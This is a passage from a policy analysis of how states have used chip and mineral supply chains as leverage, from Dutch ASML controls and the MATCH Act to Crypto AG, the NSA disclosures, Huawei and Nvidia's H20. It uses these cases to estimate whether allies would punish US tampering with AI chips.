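President Trump wanted Denmark, a US ally, to hand over Greenland. On January 17, 2026, he threatened to impose a 10 percent tariff from February 1, rising to 25 percent in June, on eight European countries that had sent small military contingents to the island. The eight included the Netherlands, the country that controls ASML.

European governments had plenty of reason to retaliate. The Dutch foreign minister called the threat blackmail. The EU had drawn up and suspended tariffs on €93 billion of American goods in an earlier trade dispute, and its members discussed letting them take effect. President Macron of France called for using the EU's anti-coercion law, which allows restrictions on exports as well as imports. The European Parliament delayed its approval of a trade deal with Washington.

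No government appears to have publicly proposed withholding ASML's machines or other chip supplies. Commentators raised the idea, but officials talked about tariffs, market access and American technology companies. Someone may have discussed ASML in private, but a threat that never became public does not show that governments would carry it out.

Trump dropped the tariffs on January 21, after talks with NATO's secretary general about a "framework" for Greenland. The dispute had lasted four days, and the EU hadn't imposed any measures of its own. American share prices had fallen sharply the day before, and many members of Congress opposed the idea, so it's hard to say how much Europe's preparations contributed.

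The Greenland dispute is fairly strong evidence that European governments don't start by using chip supplies as leverage, even when they are angry and have a law that would let them. It is weaker evidence of what they would do after months of failed talks. The dispute also differs from a tampering case because tariffs were the obvious reply to tariffs, while a government that had caught Washington tampering with chips would have no equally obvious response.

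### What the Dutch did when Washington objected to ASML's sales

The Netherlands has used ASML as a chokepoint several times, always against China and mostly because the United States asked. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed the sale of an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. The machine contained too little American content for the United States to block the sale by law, so American officials lobbied the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, and the Dutch let the license lapse in 2019. ASML lost a sale worth about $150 million and has not been able to sell an EUV machine in China since.

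The second dispute was closer to a clash between Dutch and American law. In March 2023 the Dutch announced controls that required licenses for ASML's more advanced immersion machines. That October the United States imposed its own limits on two older models, the 1970i and 1980i, citing their American parts. tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*, a Croatian report based on Reuters, says that members of the Dutch parliament asked what this meant for Dutch sovereignty and that ASML struggled to get licenses in both countries.

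The Netherlands settled the matter in September 2024 by adopting the American rule. It required Dutch licenses for the same two models, in wording that partly followed the American regulations. The Netherlands thus regained the right to issue the licenses from Washington after 11 months, but only by agreeing to the controls Washington wanted. The Dutch trade minister, Reinette Klever, said she had made the decision for the sake of Dutch security.

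The Dutch may have agreed with much of the American case, so these decisions don't prove they can't resist. But there's no sign that they threatened to withhold machines from American factories in either dispute. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports criticism in the Netherlands that the government holds Europe's strongest geopolitical lever but has let Washington push it around for years.

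### What the MATCH Act would require

In April 2026, members of Congress proposed making this kind of alignment compulsory. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, would give allies a deadline to copy American controls on chipmaking equipment for China, then impose the American controls on any ally that missed it. The House bill dates from April 2, and senators from both parties introduced their own version on April 13.

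Its sponsors complain that Dutch and Japanese companies can still sell China equipment that American companies cannot. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* names ASML, Nikon and Canon as the main targets. Chinese factories have bought heavily while they could, and by one estimate in Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, they now have at least 340 of ASML's deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the older type that includes the immersion models. That is more than twice as many as at the end of 2023.

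The 150-day deadline usually given in press reports comes from the Senate bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a different text on April 22, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026), by a vote of 36 to 8, according to Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece against the bill. The table compares the committee's text, in U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), with the Senate bill, in U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026).

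| | Senate bill | House committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| One-time extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Deadline if the bill became law on December 20, 2026 | May 19, 2027 | August 17, 2027 |
| The same, with the full extension | August 17, 2027 | October 16, 2027 |
| Servicing machines in listed Chinese factories | License needed, with a policy of refusal | License needed, with a presumption of refusal |

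Both versions allow the extension only if the ally is already taking "concrete, verifiable steps" toward matching controls, so an ally that refused wouldn't get it.

The servicing rule matters because it covers machines that ASML sold years ago. A Dutch engineer would need US permission to repair a Dutch machine in Shanghai. Both versions base this on US authority over any foreign product that contains any American content or a chip made with American technology. They would therefore extend the reasoning of the Foreign Direct Product Rule to almost everything ASML makes.

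The House text of the bill would also bypass allied governments by having the Commerce Department write directly to the chief executives of foreign toolmakers, setting out their obligations and the penalties for breaking them. If an ally adopted matching controls and later weakened them, including through lenient licensing, the department would have 60 days to reinstate the American controls. A Dutch government that formally agreed to the controls but quietly approved most license applications would risk losing control over those decisions again.

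South Korea has less reason to object because the Senate bill's countrywide controls would exclude existing foreign-owned factories in China, including the large Samsung and SK Hynix memory plants.

ASML could lose a lot of business in China, though estimates vary. China accounted for 29.1 percent of its total sales in 2025, or about €9.5 billion, and the company expects about 20 percent for 2026. IO+ estimates that ASML earns $1 billion to $1.5 billion from servicing in China and that up to $9 billion in total sales is at risk. Elsewhere, IO+ attributes a loss of 14 to 15 percent of revenue to a servicing ban. That looks too high for servicing alone and probably includes lost machine sales.

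### From committee to the defense bill

The bill might have stalled, as similar ones had, if its backers hadn't found another law to attach it to. Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act each year to set policy and spending levels for the armed forces, and legislators are very reluctant to vote it down. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that by mid-July the backers were trying to add three China-related export-control measures to the act. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that on November 12 the chairmen of three House committees called for adding the MATCH Act. By then a scandal at Nvidia had renewed worries in Congress about American technology reaching China.

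In early December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, gave the last approval needed to attach the bill. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that negotiators had changed the bill very little but had softened the rule on servicing. Toolmakers would need US government permission to service restricted machines, but would not be banned outright from doing so. How much this helps ASML depends on how often the government grants permission.

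As of December 4, 2026, the MATCH Act was not yet law. It was attached to the defense bill, which Congress still had to pass. The Dutch news agency ANP expected a vote around mid-December. According to Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026), ANP saw almost no chance of defeat while the act remained attached to the bill. Reports still disagreed about whether allies would have 150 days or about eight months.

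### How Europe responded

The Dutch government publicly opposed the bill from the start. IO+'s *Government clashes with U.S. over strict ASML export rules* (2026) reported in May that the government insisted on remaining responsible for its own export controls. By October, Prime Minister Rob Jetten had raised the bill with President Trump, according to RUSI's *Why the Netherlands Must Hold the Line on ASML*. On November 25, Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen told reporters in Beijing that his government was working to stop the bill from passing.

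EU trade ministers discussed the dispute on November 30 at a meeting that the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, joined by video. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, quoted the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, as saying that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed". France and Ireland backed the Dutch. Poland's representative was more cautious and urged the EU and the United States to cooperate on China instead of threatening each other, according to UA.News' *EU backs Netherlands in ASML dispute with US*. Greer agreed to keep talking but stressed that the bill had come from Congress.

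Two days later in Paris, Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise." Macron, standing beside him, said Europe had to show solidarity with a member state under economic pressure but didn't name the United States, according to Reuters' *Le Premier ministre néerlandais qualifie de « extrêmement imprudentes » les mesures*. Jetten planned to raise the matter with Trump again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. He also said he would write to Congress, as Dutch members of parliament had already done. European officials feared their objections would come too late, according to UA.News' *Premier Holandii krytykuje amerykański MATCH Act*, which summarizes Politico's reporting.

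These governments all tried to change an American decision by lobbying the people who would make it. Some may have expected to lose in Congress, because the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was already saying that the Trump administration could choose not to put the law into effect, according to tv3.lt's *ES ragina JAV neriboti ASML įrangos eksporto į Kiniją*. The House version would make that difficult, because it forbids the Commerce Department from using the extension to accept allied controls weaker than the American ones.

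The Netherlands could refuse to comply by letting the deadline pass without matching the controls, or ASML could refuse by continuing to service Chinese machines without American permission. Neither could happen before the bill became law. According to the Russian technology site CNews, a trade expert consulted by Reuters suggested that the EU might then use its Blocking Statute.

The EU adopted its Blocking Statute in 1996 in response to American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. It forbids European companies from obeying the foreign laws on an official list, stops European courts from enforcing foreign judgments based on those laws, and lets companies sue for losses the laws have caused them. A company can ask the European Commission for permission to comply if disobeying would seriously damage it. The EU would have to add the MATCH Act to the list before the statute applied to it, a process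 that took about two months for American sanctions on Iran in 2018.

Large European companies, like SWIFT, obeyed the American sanctions despite the EU's Blocking Statute, because they cared more about the American market than about a European fine. ASML would have even less freedom to defy Washington, since it can't finish an EUV machine without its light source from San Diego. If the EU ordered it to ignore the MATCH Act, ASML would probably ask the EU for permission to comply. The Blocking Statute might still help in negotiations by showing that the EU was prepared for a long dispute, but it wouldn't hurt American chipmakers.

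Retaliation would impose such a cost, but by early December Europeans had only hinted at it. The French trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, said that "all European Union instruments remain available" and that the EU would respond if companies such as ASML suffered, but that Paris would not react impulsively. The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten calls US MATCH Act chip restrictions 'extremely unwise'* (2026) carried a headline saying that Brussels was weighing retaliation. According to CNews, the Dutch government said it would consider national and EU measures, including countermeasures, if the bill passed.

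None of these officials has publicly proposed withholding lithography machines, spare parts or servicing from factories in the United States. If the EU did retaliate, it would most likely use the anti-coercion law, since the MATCH Act threatens economic harm to make a member state change its policy. But the Commission may take about four months to examine a case, and member states then have eight to ten weeks to decide whether coercion has occurred. If the EU started on the day the bill became law, it might need six months just to reach that finding, a month longer than the Senate's deadline.

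Until then, the Dutch can adopt the American controls themselves, as they did in 2024, and keep the right to issue the licenses. They have objected much more loudly this time and have more European support, but under the bill they still have to choose between applying the controls themselves and having Washington apply them. They would probably find it easiest to accept the softened version, which would still let Dutch engineers service Chinese machines with approval.

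### What the disputes suggest about a

The Netherlands has had at least four occasions to use ASML against Washington: the EUV sale in 2019, the American limits on older machines in 2023, Greenland, and the MATCH Act. It didn't withhold anything from American factories on any of them. This record lowers any sensible estimate of *a*, the chance that someone cuts supply after convincing exposure, but four cases are too few to distinguish a 25 percent chance of acting each time from a 10 percent chance. If the occasions were independent, the Dutch would hold back on all four about 32 percent of the time at the higher rate and about 66 percent at the lower. In the earlier examples, the difference between a 10 and a 25 percent chance decides whether a complete cut-off deters tampering.

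The occasions weren't independent either, and the MATCH Act dispute isn't over. The Dutch reaction is still informative, because the government considers the bill a violation of sovereignty and ASML could lose billions. In eight months, the government made speeches, wrote letters and looked for allies. The earlier estimate of an even chance of a quiet Dutch slowdown after a backdoor is discovered in Dutch data centers now looks a little high. One in three seems more reasonable, though it is still a guess.

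Japan's treatment of South Korea is the main reason not to make the estimate much lower. Japan restricted exports of chip materials to South Korea, a fellow American ally, over court rulings about forced labor, a far less urgent matter than a hidden switch in a hospital's computers. It chose a mild, deniable penalty and kept it up for years. Japan didn't have to fear serious harm from South Korea, so the case is better evidence of how allies would treat a smaller producer caught tampering than of how they would treat the United States.

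None of these disputes concerned tampering, and Washington made its demands over Greenland and ASML openly. Allies that caught the United States breaking an agreement it had signed would have a better justification for acting than the Dutch have had so far. But they would have to prove the violation, which none of the governments in these disputes needed to do.

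## What followed when states were caught or suspected of tampering

An ally that caught the United States tampering with AI chips would be responding to deception, which neither Greenland nor the MATCH Act involved. Governments have previously compromised technology that other states relied on. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and documents leaked in 2013 showed that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had exploited American companies' products and networks. Several American allies feared that China could do the same through Huawei, and in 2025 China accused Nvidia of selling it chips with hidden controls.

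### Crypto AG

Crypto AG sold encryption machines to governments. According to Swissinfo's *No official outcry in Swiss Crypto spying affair*, the CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, bought the company through middlemen in 1970 for $8.5 million. The agencies could then give its engineers direct instructions, and they read messages from more than 100 countries. Euronews (2020) reported that they spied on allies as well as enemies.

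The Crypto AG operation became public in February 2020, when journalists published parts of the CIA's secret history of it. The evidence was unusually strong for a case of spying. *Fall Crypto AG* (Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, 2020), the report of the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, found no reason to doubt that the CIA document was authentic. Attribution was easy because the document named the agencies, but it would be hard for a flaw in a chip.

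The committee criticized Swiss officials most harshly. Swiss intelligence had learned in 1993 that foreign agencies owned Crypto AG and that the company exported machines with weak encryption. It let the exports continue and collected the technical details it needed to read the messages too, later with American consent. The committee considered this cooperation legal but held the Swiss authorities partly responsible for what the company did. It also criticized the intelligence service for keeping this from successive defense ministers until 2019.

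No customer or ally appears to have penalized the United States or Germany. The Brussels Times' *CIA and German intelligence spied on Belgium for almost 30 years* reports that Belgium was among the targets and that its intelligence watchdog opened an inquiry. The governments that had been Crypto's customers were especially quiet because, according to Swissinfo, complaining would have meant admitting their own negligence. Switzerland also escaped penalties. *Fall Crypto AG* (2021), the Swiss cabinet's (Bundesrat's) reply to the committee, noted hardly any reaction from other states.

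The exposure came too late for customers to retaliate by canceling orders, because Crypto AG had broken up in 2018. Customers had been warned much earlier. Iran arrested a Crypto salesman in 1992 on suspicion of espionage and held him for nine months, and American newspapers reported on the company's ties to the NSA in 1995. Argentina, Italy and several other customers reportedly canceled or suspended contracts in the 1990s, but Iran soon resumed buying. The Soviet Union and China had never bought Crypto's machines.

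Switzerland did cut off supplies, but the company it hurt was probably innocent. In December 2019, knowing that the story was about to break, the economics ministry suspended the general export licenses of two successor firms. One of them, Crypto International, had Swedish owners who had taken over part of the business in 2018. In June 2020 the cabinet postponed decisions on 15 individual export applications until prosecutors finished investigating. Parliament's Control Delegation concluded that the suspension was unlawful and that the ministry apparently wanted to avoid bad press. The cabinet rejected both findings, saying it had serious doubts about the firms' internal controls. Prosecutors dropped the case in December 2020.

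By then Crypto International had cut 80 jobs, largely because of the export ban, according to Swissinfo's *Crypto affair prompts tensions between Switzerland and Sweden*. Its customers had been less worried than the Swiss government. Swissinfo's *Crypto International blames Swiss government for imminent demise* quotes the company as saying that foreign governments, including some in the EU, had kept placing orders. Although the CIA had run the operation, Sweden retaliated against Switzerland. Its foreign minister, Ann Linde, canceled a meeting with her Swiss counterpart over the ban, as Schneier noted in *Swiss-Swedish Diplomatic Row Over Crypto AG*.

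### The NSA disclosures of 2013–14

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of secret documents. Most were about surveillance through American internet and telephone companies, but some described NSA staff intercepting network equipment on its way to foreign customers and altering it. Foreign buyers therefore had reason to distrust American hardware as well as American services.

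Allied governments protested loudly against American spying but did little about it. In October 2013 the German government said it had information that the United States might be monitoring Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. The European Parliament voted that month to suspend the agreement that gives the United States access to SWIFT payment data, but the European Commission kept it in force. Germany expelled the CIA's station chief in July 2014, after uncovering two suspected American spies. A year later German prosecutors dropped their investigation of the phone tapping for lack of evidence that would stand up in court. No ally is known to have withheld a critical product from the United States.

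American companies did lose some contracts. President Dilma Rousseff of Brazil, whose messages the NSA had reportedly read, called off a state visit to Washington. In December 2013 Brazil chose Saab of Sweden over Boeing for an order of 36 fighter jets worth about $4.5 billion. A Brazilian official told Reuters that the NSA affair had ruined Boeing's chances. Officially, Brazil chose Saab for its price, performance and willingness to share technology, and Saab's offer was the cheapest. Saab's jet has an American engine, so Brazil still depended on the United States.

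In June 2014 Germany's interior ministry announced that it would let Verizon's contract for government communications run out and give the work to Deutsche Telekom. The decision was clearly a response to the disclosures, but the contract was a tiny part of Verizon's business.

Early forecasts of the total damage were much larger. In August 2013 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, estimated that American cloud-computing companies could lose $22 billion to $35 billion over three years. An analyst at the research firm Forrester thought losses across the industry could reach $180 billion by 2016. Forrester published a much lower estimate in 2015.

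Sales figures show no damage on that scale. Amazon's cloud revenue rose from $3.1 billion in 2013 to $12.2 billion in 2016. European cloud companies' share of the European market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to about 15 percent in 2022, according to Synergy Research Group, although they should have gained the most from distrust of American companies. Amazon might have grown faster without the disclosures, but most European customers evidently considered the alternatives worse than the risk of NSA spying.

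The network-equipment maker Cisco suffered more visibly. In November 2013 it reported that orders had fallen 18 percent in China, 25 percent in Brazil and 30 percent in Russia compared with a year earlier. Orders also fell 18 percent in Mexico and India, so a general slump in emerging markets probably explains much of the decline. Reuters found that the Chinese central government's approved purchasing list had included 60 Cisco products in 2012 and none by late 2014.

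The longest-lasting European penalty came from the courts. In October 2015 the EU's highest court struck down the main arrangement for sending Europeans' personal data to the United States, because American surveillance law didn't protect that data well enough. In 2023 Ireland's data protection regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for continuing to send Europeans' data to the United States, although Meta didn't control American surveillance policy.

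American companies did make the NSA's spying harder, though, to protect their own sales. Google encrypted the traffic between its data centers, Apple encrypted its phones by default, and Cisco began sending some equipment to addresses unconnected with the customer. A chip designer that feared losing foreign buyers might likewise resist a government request for hidden access. It could do much less if the government altered the chips' firmware itself.

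### Huawei's exclusion from allied networks

Several American allies took much stronger action against Huawei, though nobody had publicly proved that the Chinese government had planted a backdoor in the company's equipment.

| Country | Decision | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | August 2018 | No Huawei equipment in 5G networks |
| United Kingdom | July 2020 | No new 5G purchases after 2020, removal by the end of 2027 |
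| Sweden | October 2020 | None in new 5G networks, removal of existing equipment by January 2025 |
| Canada | May 2022 | Removal from 5G by June 2024 and from 4G by the end of 2027 |
| Germany | July 2024 | Removal from core networks by the end of 2026, and of some management systems by the end of 2029 |

Australia's government based its decision on future risk, saying that no technical safeguard could remove the risk posed by companies answerable to a foreign government's orders. British inspectors, who had examined Huawei's products for years at a special center, reported serious, widespread software defects in 2019 but did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them. American officials said in 2020 that Huawei could secretly enter mobile networks through access points meant for the police. Huawei denied this, and the officials released no proof.

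The United States pressed other countries hard not to use Huawei equipment. In February 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo warned that the United States would find it harder to work alongside countries that did. A month later the American ambassador in Berlin told the German government that the United States might share less intelligence with it. Germany still took more than five years to agree on a phase-out, which suggests that American pressure alone wasn't enough.

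The exclusions were expensive for the countries that imposed them. The British government expected its restrictions to delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion. The United States has set aside about $5 billion to help small American carriers remove Huawei and ZTE equipment. Both governments were willing to bear these costs over suspected tampering, but they could buy from Ericsson, Nokia or Samsung instead, and Britain had American support.

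Huawei lost more from suppliers than from these buyers. In 2020 the United States used the Foreign Direct Product Rule to cut Huawei off from foreign-made chips. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* quotes a study by Guillaume Beaumier and Madison Cartwright, which found that the August 2020 version of the rule significantly disrupted Huawei's chip supplies. Huawei's revenue fell by about 29 percent the following year, partly because it had sold one of its phone brands. So suppliers can impose a severe penalty over suspected tampering, but in this case the United States forced them to.

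Governments on better terms with China reacted differently. In January 2018 *Le Monde* reported that computers at the African Union's headquarters in Ethiopia, which China had paid for, had sent data to Shanghai every night for five years. Huawei had supplied some of the building's computer systems. China denied the report and African Union officials dismissed it in public, though the organization had reportedly replaced its servers. In 2019 the African Union signed a new cooperation agreement with Huawei.

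### Nvidia's H20

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China and limited its performance to meet American export rules. In July 2025, shortly after the Trump administration allowed sales to resume, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over "backdoor security risks". According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the regulator cited claims from American experts that the chips could track users' locations or shut down remotely. The regulator published no technical evidence, and Nvidia denied that the chips had a backdoor.

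A bill in Congress made the accusation plausible. Senator Tom Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from diverting advanced AI chips to China. According to CSIS, the bill would require location checks on exported chips within 180 days. The Commerce and Defense Departments would then study stronger features, such as protection against tampering or a way to slow a chip down, and could require them within two years. The bill prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process.

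The location checks wouldn't require a new kind of chip. Kellerman reports that a start-up programmed an Nvidia H100 to exchange signals with Google's data centers and used the response times to locate the chip to within 500 kilometers. CSIS estimates that a worldwide system would need a firmware update costing less than $1 million and 100 to 500 reference servers costing $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. But critics say that users could fake the signals and that many data centers are deliberately cut off from the internet.

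These features would be public, so they wouldn't count as tampering, but foreign buyers might still object to them. Kellerman quotes a clause allowing the Commerce Department to keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. He argues that this would shift a great deal of power to the United States, which might order companies to disable chips abroad during a war.

The industry has become less opposed to tracking since then. In March 2026 the US chip industry's association called the requirements potentially unworkable. But Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that, according to Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the House bill, Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them. Nvidia has not confirmed this. On November 30 it announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the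 United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies chips' identity and location for American government audits. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 processors.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, and the Senate included the act in its version of the annual defense bill. Eastland reported on December 4 that negotiators had cleared it for the final version, along with the MATCH Act.

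Nvidia now openly advertises the kind of location tracking that China claimed was in the H20. This doesn't show that the H20 secretly had it in 2025, and there is still no public evidence for China's claim about remote shutdown. But Foster plans a stricter bill for next year that would require advanced chips to have a license to operate and to check it before connecting. Such a license would resemble the operating licenses proposed for AI agreements, except that other countries would presumably have no say in issuing it.

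Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20 soon after the accusation, especially for government work. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October. In November 2025 Beijing reportedly told state-funded data centers to use only Chinese AI chips. Nvidia said in August 2026 that its revenue from Chinese data centers was near zero, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The company still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October, presumably mostly for uses outside data centers.

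The backdoor accusation can explain only part of this collapse. American export controls had already interrupted H20 sales, and Beijing wanted to build up its own chipmakers anyway. The accusation may have been mainly an excuse.

CSIS worries that tracking will also drive away friendlier buyers. It notes that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying American F-35 fighters, partly because of cost and partly over fears that Washington could control the jets through software. It expects European and Israeli chipmakers to benefit, but they seem unlikely to do so soon in the most advanced AI chips, because neither Europe nor Israel has a real substitute for Nvidia's.

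### Did proof or alignment decide who paid?

| Case | Public evidence | Accuser and accused | Other suppliers | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG, 2020 | Very strong | Mostly friendly | Crypto AG had already closed | No penalty for the United States or Germany |
| NSA, Europe and Brazil | Strong | Friendly | Good for jets and networks, poor for cloud services | A few lost contracts, and restrictions on data transfers |
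| NSA, China | Strong | Rivals | Huawei and other Chinese firms | Cisco lost its place on a government purchasing list |
| Huawei, American allies | Weak | Rivals | Ericsson, Nokia, Samsung | Exclusion from 5G networks |
| Huawei, African Union | Press reports | Friendly | Available, often at a higher price | A new agreement with Huawei |
| Nvidia H20, China | Weak | Rivals | Less capable Chinese chips | Data-center sales near zero |

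Political alignment explains the penalties better than proof does. If proof had decided them, the United States would have suffered most, over Crypto AG, and Huawei would have kept much of its allied business. The heaviest penalties in the table, Huawei's exclusion from 5G networks and the collapse of Nvidia's data-center sales in China, fell on companies from rival countries. Friendly governments imposed milder penalties or none. The sanctions paradox would also predict this pattern.

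The NSA disclosures are the clearest test because everyone could read the same documents. China removed Cisco from its purchasing list, while most of America's allies kept buying from the company. China's response can't be explained by its having stronger evidence than the allies. Distrust wasn't its only motive, however, since it also wanted to help its own manufacturers.

However, alignment doesn't fully explain how states responded. In January 2020 Britain decided to let Huawei supply up to 35 percent of the less sensitive parts of its 5G networks. It reversed that decision in July without any new public proof of a backdoor. The main official reason was that new American export rules, which made Huawei a less dependable supplier, would force it to use unfamiliar components that British inspectors couldn't properly check. Alignment probably mattered too, because relations with China were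 getting worse over Hong Kong and many of the government's own legislators wanted a ban.

A simple rule makes sense of most of these decisions. Let *p* be the chance, in the buyer's view, that a supplier's government has tampered with the product or will do so. *H* is the harm the buyer expects if it does, and *s* is the cost of switching to another supplier. The buyer switches if

p × H > s

Suppose, using invented figures, that switching costs $2 billion. If the buyer is certain that an ally has tampered but the harm would be only $1 billion, it stays. If there is a 10 percent chance that a rival has tampered, and the harm in a war would be $50 billion, the expected loss is $5 billion and the buyer switches. Punishing a rival on weak evidence can therefore be reasonable. Proof raises *p*, the probability of tampering, while alignment mostly affects *H*, the harm. Comparing the expected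 loss with the cost of switching also explains why Germany could easily replace Verizon while European companies stayed with Amazon.

Under this rule, a hidden switch in chips that run Dutch hospitals would be treated more seriously than ordinary spying, because *H* would be far larger. But *s* would also be larger, because Nvidia's main competitors are American too, and a buyer that distrusted the US government would gain little by changing to one of them. The other large source of AI chips is China, which most allies trust even less. If the United States altered only the chips in its own buildings, foreign customers might see no reason to change suppliers.

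Lost sales would still add somewhat to the expected penalty for tampering, on top of any supply cut-off. But Nvidia would bear most of that loss, and the officials who ordered the tampering might not care much about Nvidia's revenue. To hurt the government's own AI program, allies would have to withhold chips, machines or materials, and none did that to the United States over Crypto AG or the NSA.

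## China as punisher and as punished

China has repeatedly withheld minerals from the United States since 2023, and in 2025 Washington relaxed some of its technology controls to get them back. No American ally has tried anything comparable. China is also the main target of American, Dutch and Japanese chip controls, so its experience shows how well a supply penalty works once it is in force.

### China's mineral controls

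Gallium is used in power electronics, radar and the lasers that carry data between servers. Germanium is used in fiber-optic cable and infrared lenses. Rare earths are 17 metals, a few of which are used to make strong magnets for the motors in cars, missiles and chipmaking machines. An AI processor contains very little of any of these, so a mineral ban would hurt AI data centers mostly through the equipment around the processor and the machines that make it.

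| Chinese control | Start | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licenses for gallium and germanium exports to any country | August 2023 | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States | December 2024 | Suspended until January 27, 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use goods for the US military | December 2024 | In force |
| Licenses for seven rare earths and magnets made from them | April 2025 | In force |
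| Wider rare-earth controls, including on foreign-made goods | October 2025 | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |

China at first only required licenses to export gallium and germanium, but its recorded exports of both fell to almost nothing in August 2023 while companies waited for approval. In December 2024, a day after the Biden administration widened its chip controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Some restricted material still got through, as it has under American controls on China. American imports of antimony from Thailand and Mexico soon rose sharply, and much of it had probably come from China.

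These minerals don't all give China the same power. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites US Geological Survey estimates that China produced 99 percent of the world's low-purity gallium in 2025 but mined only 36 percent of its antimony. The former US sanctions official Edward Fishman argues that a country needs a near monopoly to control a chokepoint. China meets that test in low-purity gallium and in rare earths, where Fishman puts its share of refining at roughly 90 percent, but not in antimony mining.

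The October 2025 controls were the most ambitious. Under China's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), a foreign company would need a Chinese license to export certain magnets, parts containing them, or materials for coating chips if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of the item's value. A $10,000 motor containing $10 of Chinese dysprosium would meet that threshold. The notice also covered listed goods that foreign factories made with Chinese rare-earth technology. China would refuse most licenses for military uses and decide case by case on materials for advanced chips, the machines that produce them, and AI with potential military uses.

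The law firm Crowell & Moring describes these rules as China's versions of the American rules on minimum content and foreign direct products. China also extended its controls to subsidiaries at least half owned by listed companies, which Mayer Brown (2025) compares to a recent American rule. China had long held jurisdiction over the refineries, which is the first of Farrell and Newman's two conditions for using a hub, and it was now creating the legal means to use them. Beijing would also have learned in detail from license applications who was making chips with Chinese materials, much as Washington learned from SWIFT's records who was paying whom.

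### How Washington traded technology controls for minerals

China introduced the rare-earth licenses of April 2025 in response to President Trump's tariffs. By May, its magnet exports were about three quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford had closed a Chicago car plant for a week because it lacked magnets. Other carmakers had good reason to worry, since many had only weeks of stock. But the known stoppages were much smaller than the near-shutdown of the American car industry that a speaker in a Hoover Institution discussion described.

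The two governments agreed in Geneva in May to lower their tariffs. Washington then accused Beijing of delaying the rare-earth licenses and stopped sales of chip-design software, among other things, to China. After talks in London in June, China promised to approve more licenses and the United States lifted the software ban. In July the Trump administration also let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was part of the deal over magnets.

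The same thing happened on a larger scale that fall. In late September the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklist. China announced its wider rare-earth controls ten days later, and Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, on October 30. The United States suspended the ownership rule for a year and dropped the tariff threat. It also cut an existing tariff on Chinese goods from 20 percent to 10 percent, according to the law firm Wiley's *United States and China Negotiate One-Year Trade Deal* (2025). China suspended the October controls and, soon afterwards, its December 2024 minerals ban.

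In *The Weaponized World Economy*, published that summer, Farrell and Newman had already argued that the United States had to defend itself in a world where other powers have chokepoints too, a situation they compare to the spread of nuclear weapons. In a passage that Farrell quotes in *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, they write that Washington was "ratcheting back its own threats" to keep adversaries from crippling vital parts of the US economy. They also criticize the administration for dismantling the expertise it needs to respond.

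This is a change from 2022, when Farrell excluded rare earths from weaponized interdependence because other countries could process them if they accepted the pollution. They still could, but a new refinery takes years to build, and a car plant can run out of magnets in three weeks. In Keohane and Nye's terms, the United States gave in because of its sensitivity (the harm a cutoff does before a country can adjust), before anyone had found out its vulnerability (the harm that remains after it adjusts).

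China's leverage will probably shrink as buyers find other suppliers. Mint's *While US-China agreement offers trade relief* describes research which found that American companies affected by the 2018–19 trade war took three years on average to find a new Asian supplier outside China. After that effort, many may keep the new supplier even if it costs more. But gallium refiners are harder to replace than laptop assemblers, so China may have several years left to use its strongest mineral controls.

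### The truce in late 2026

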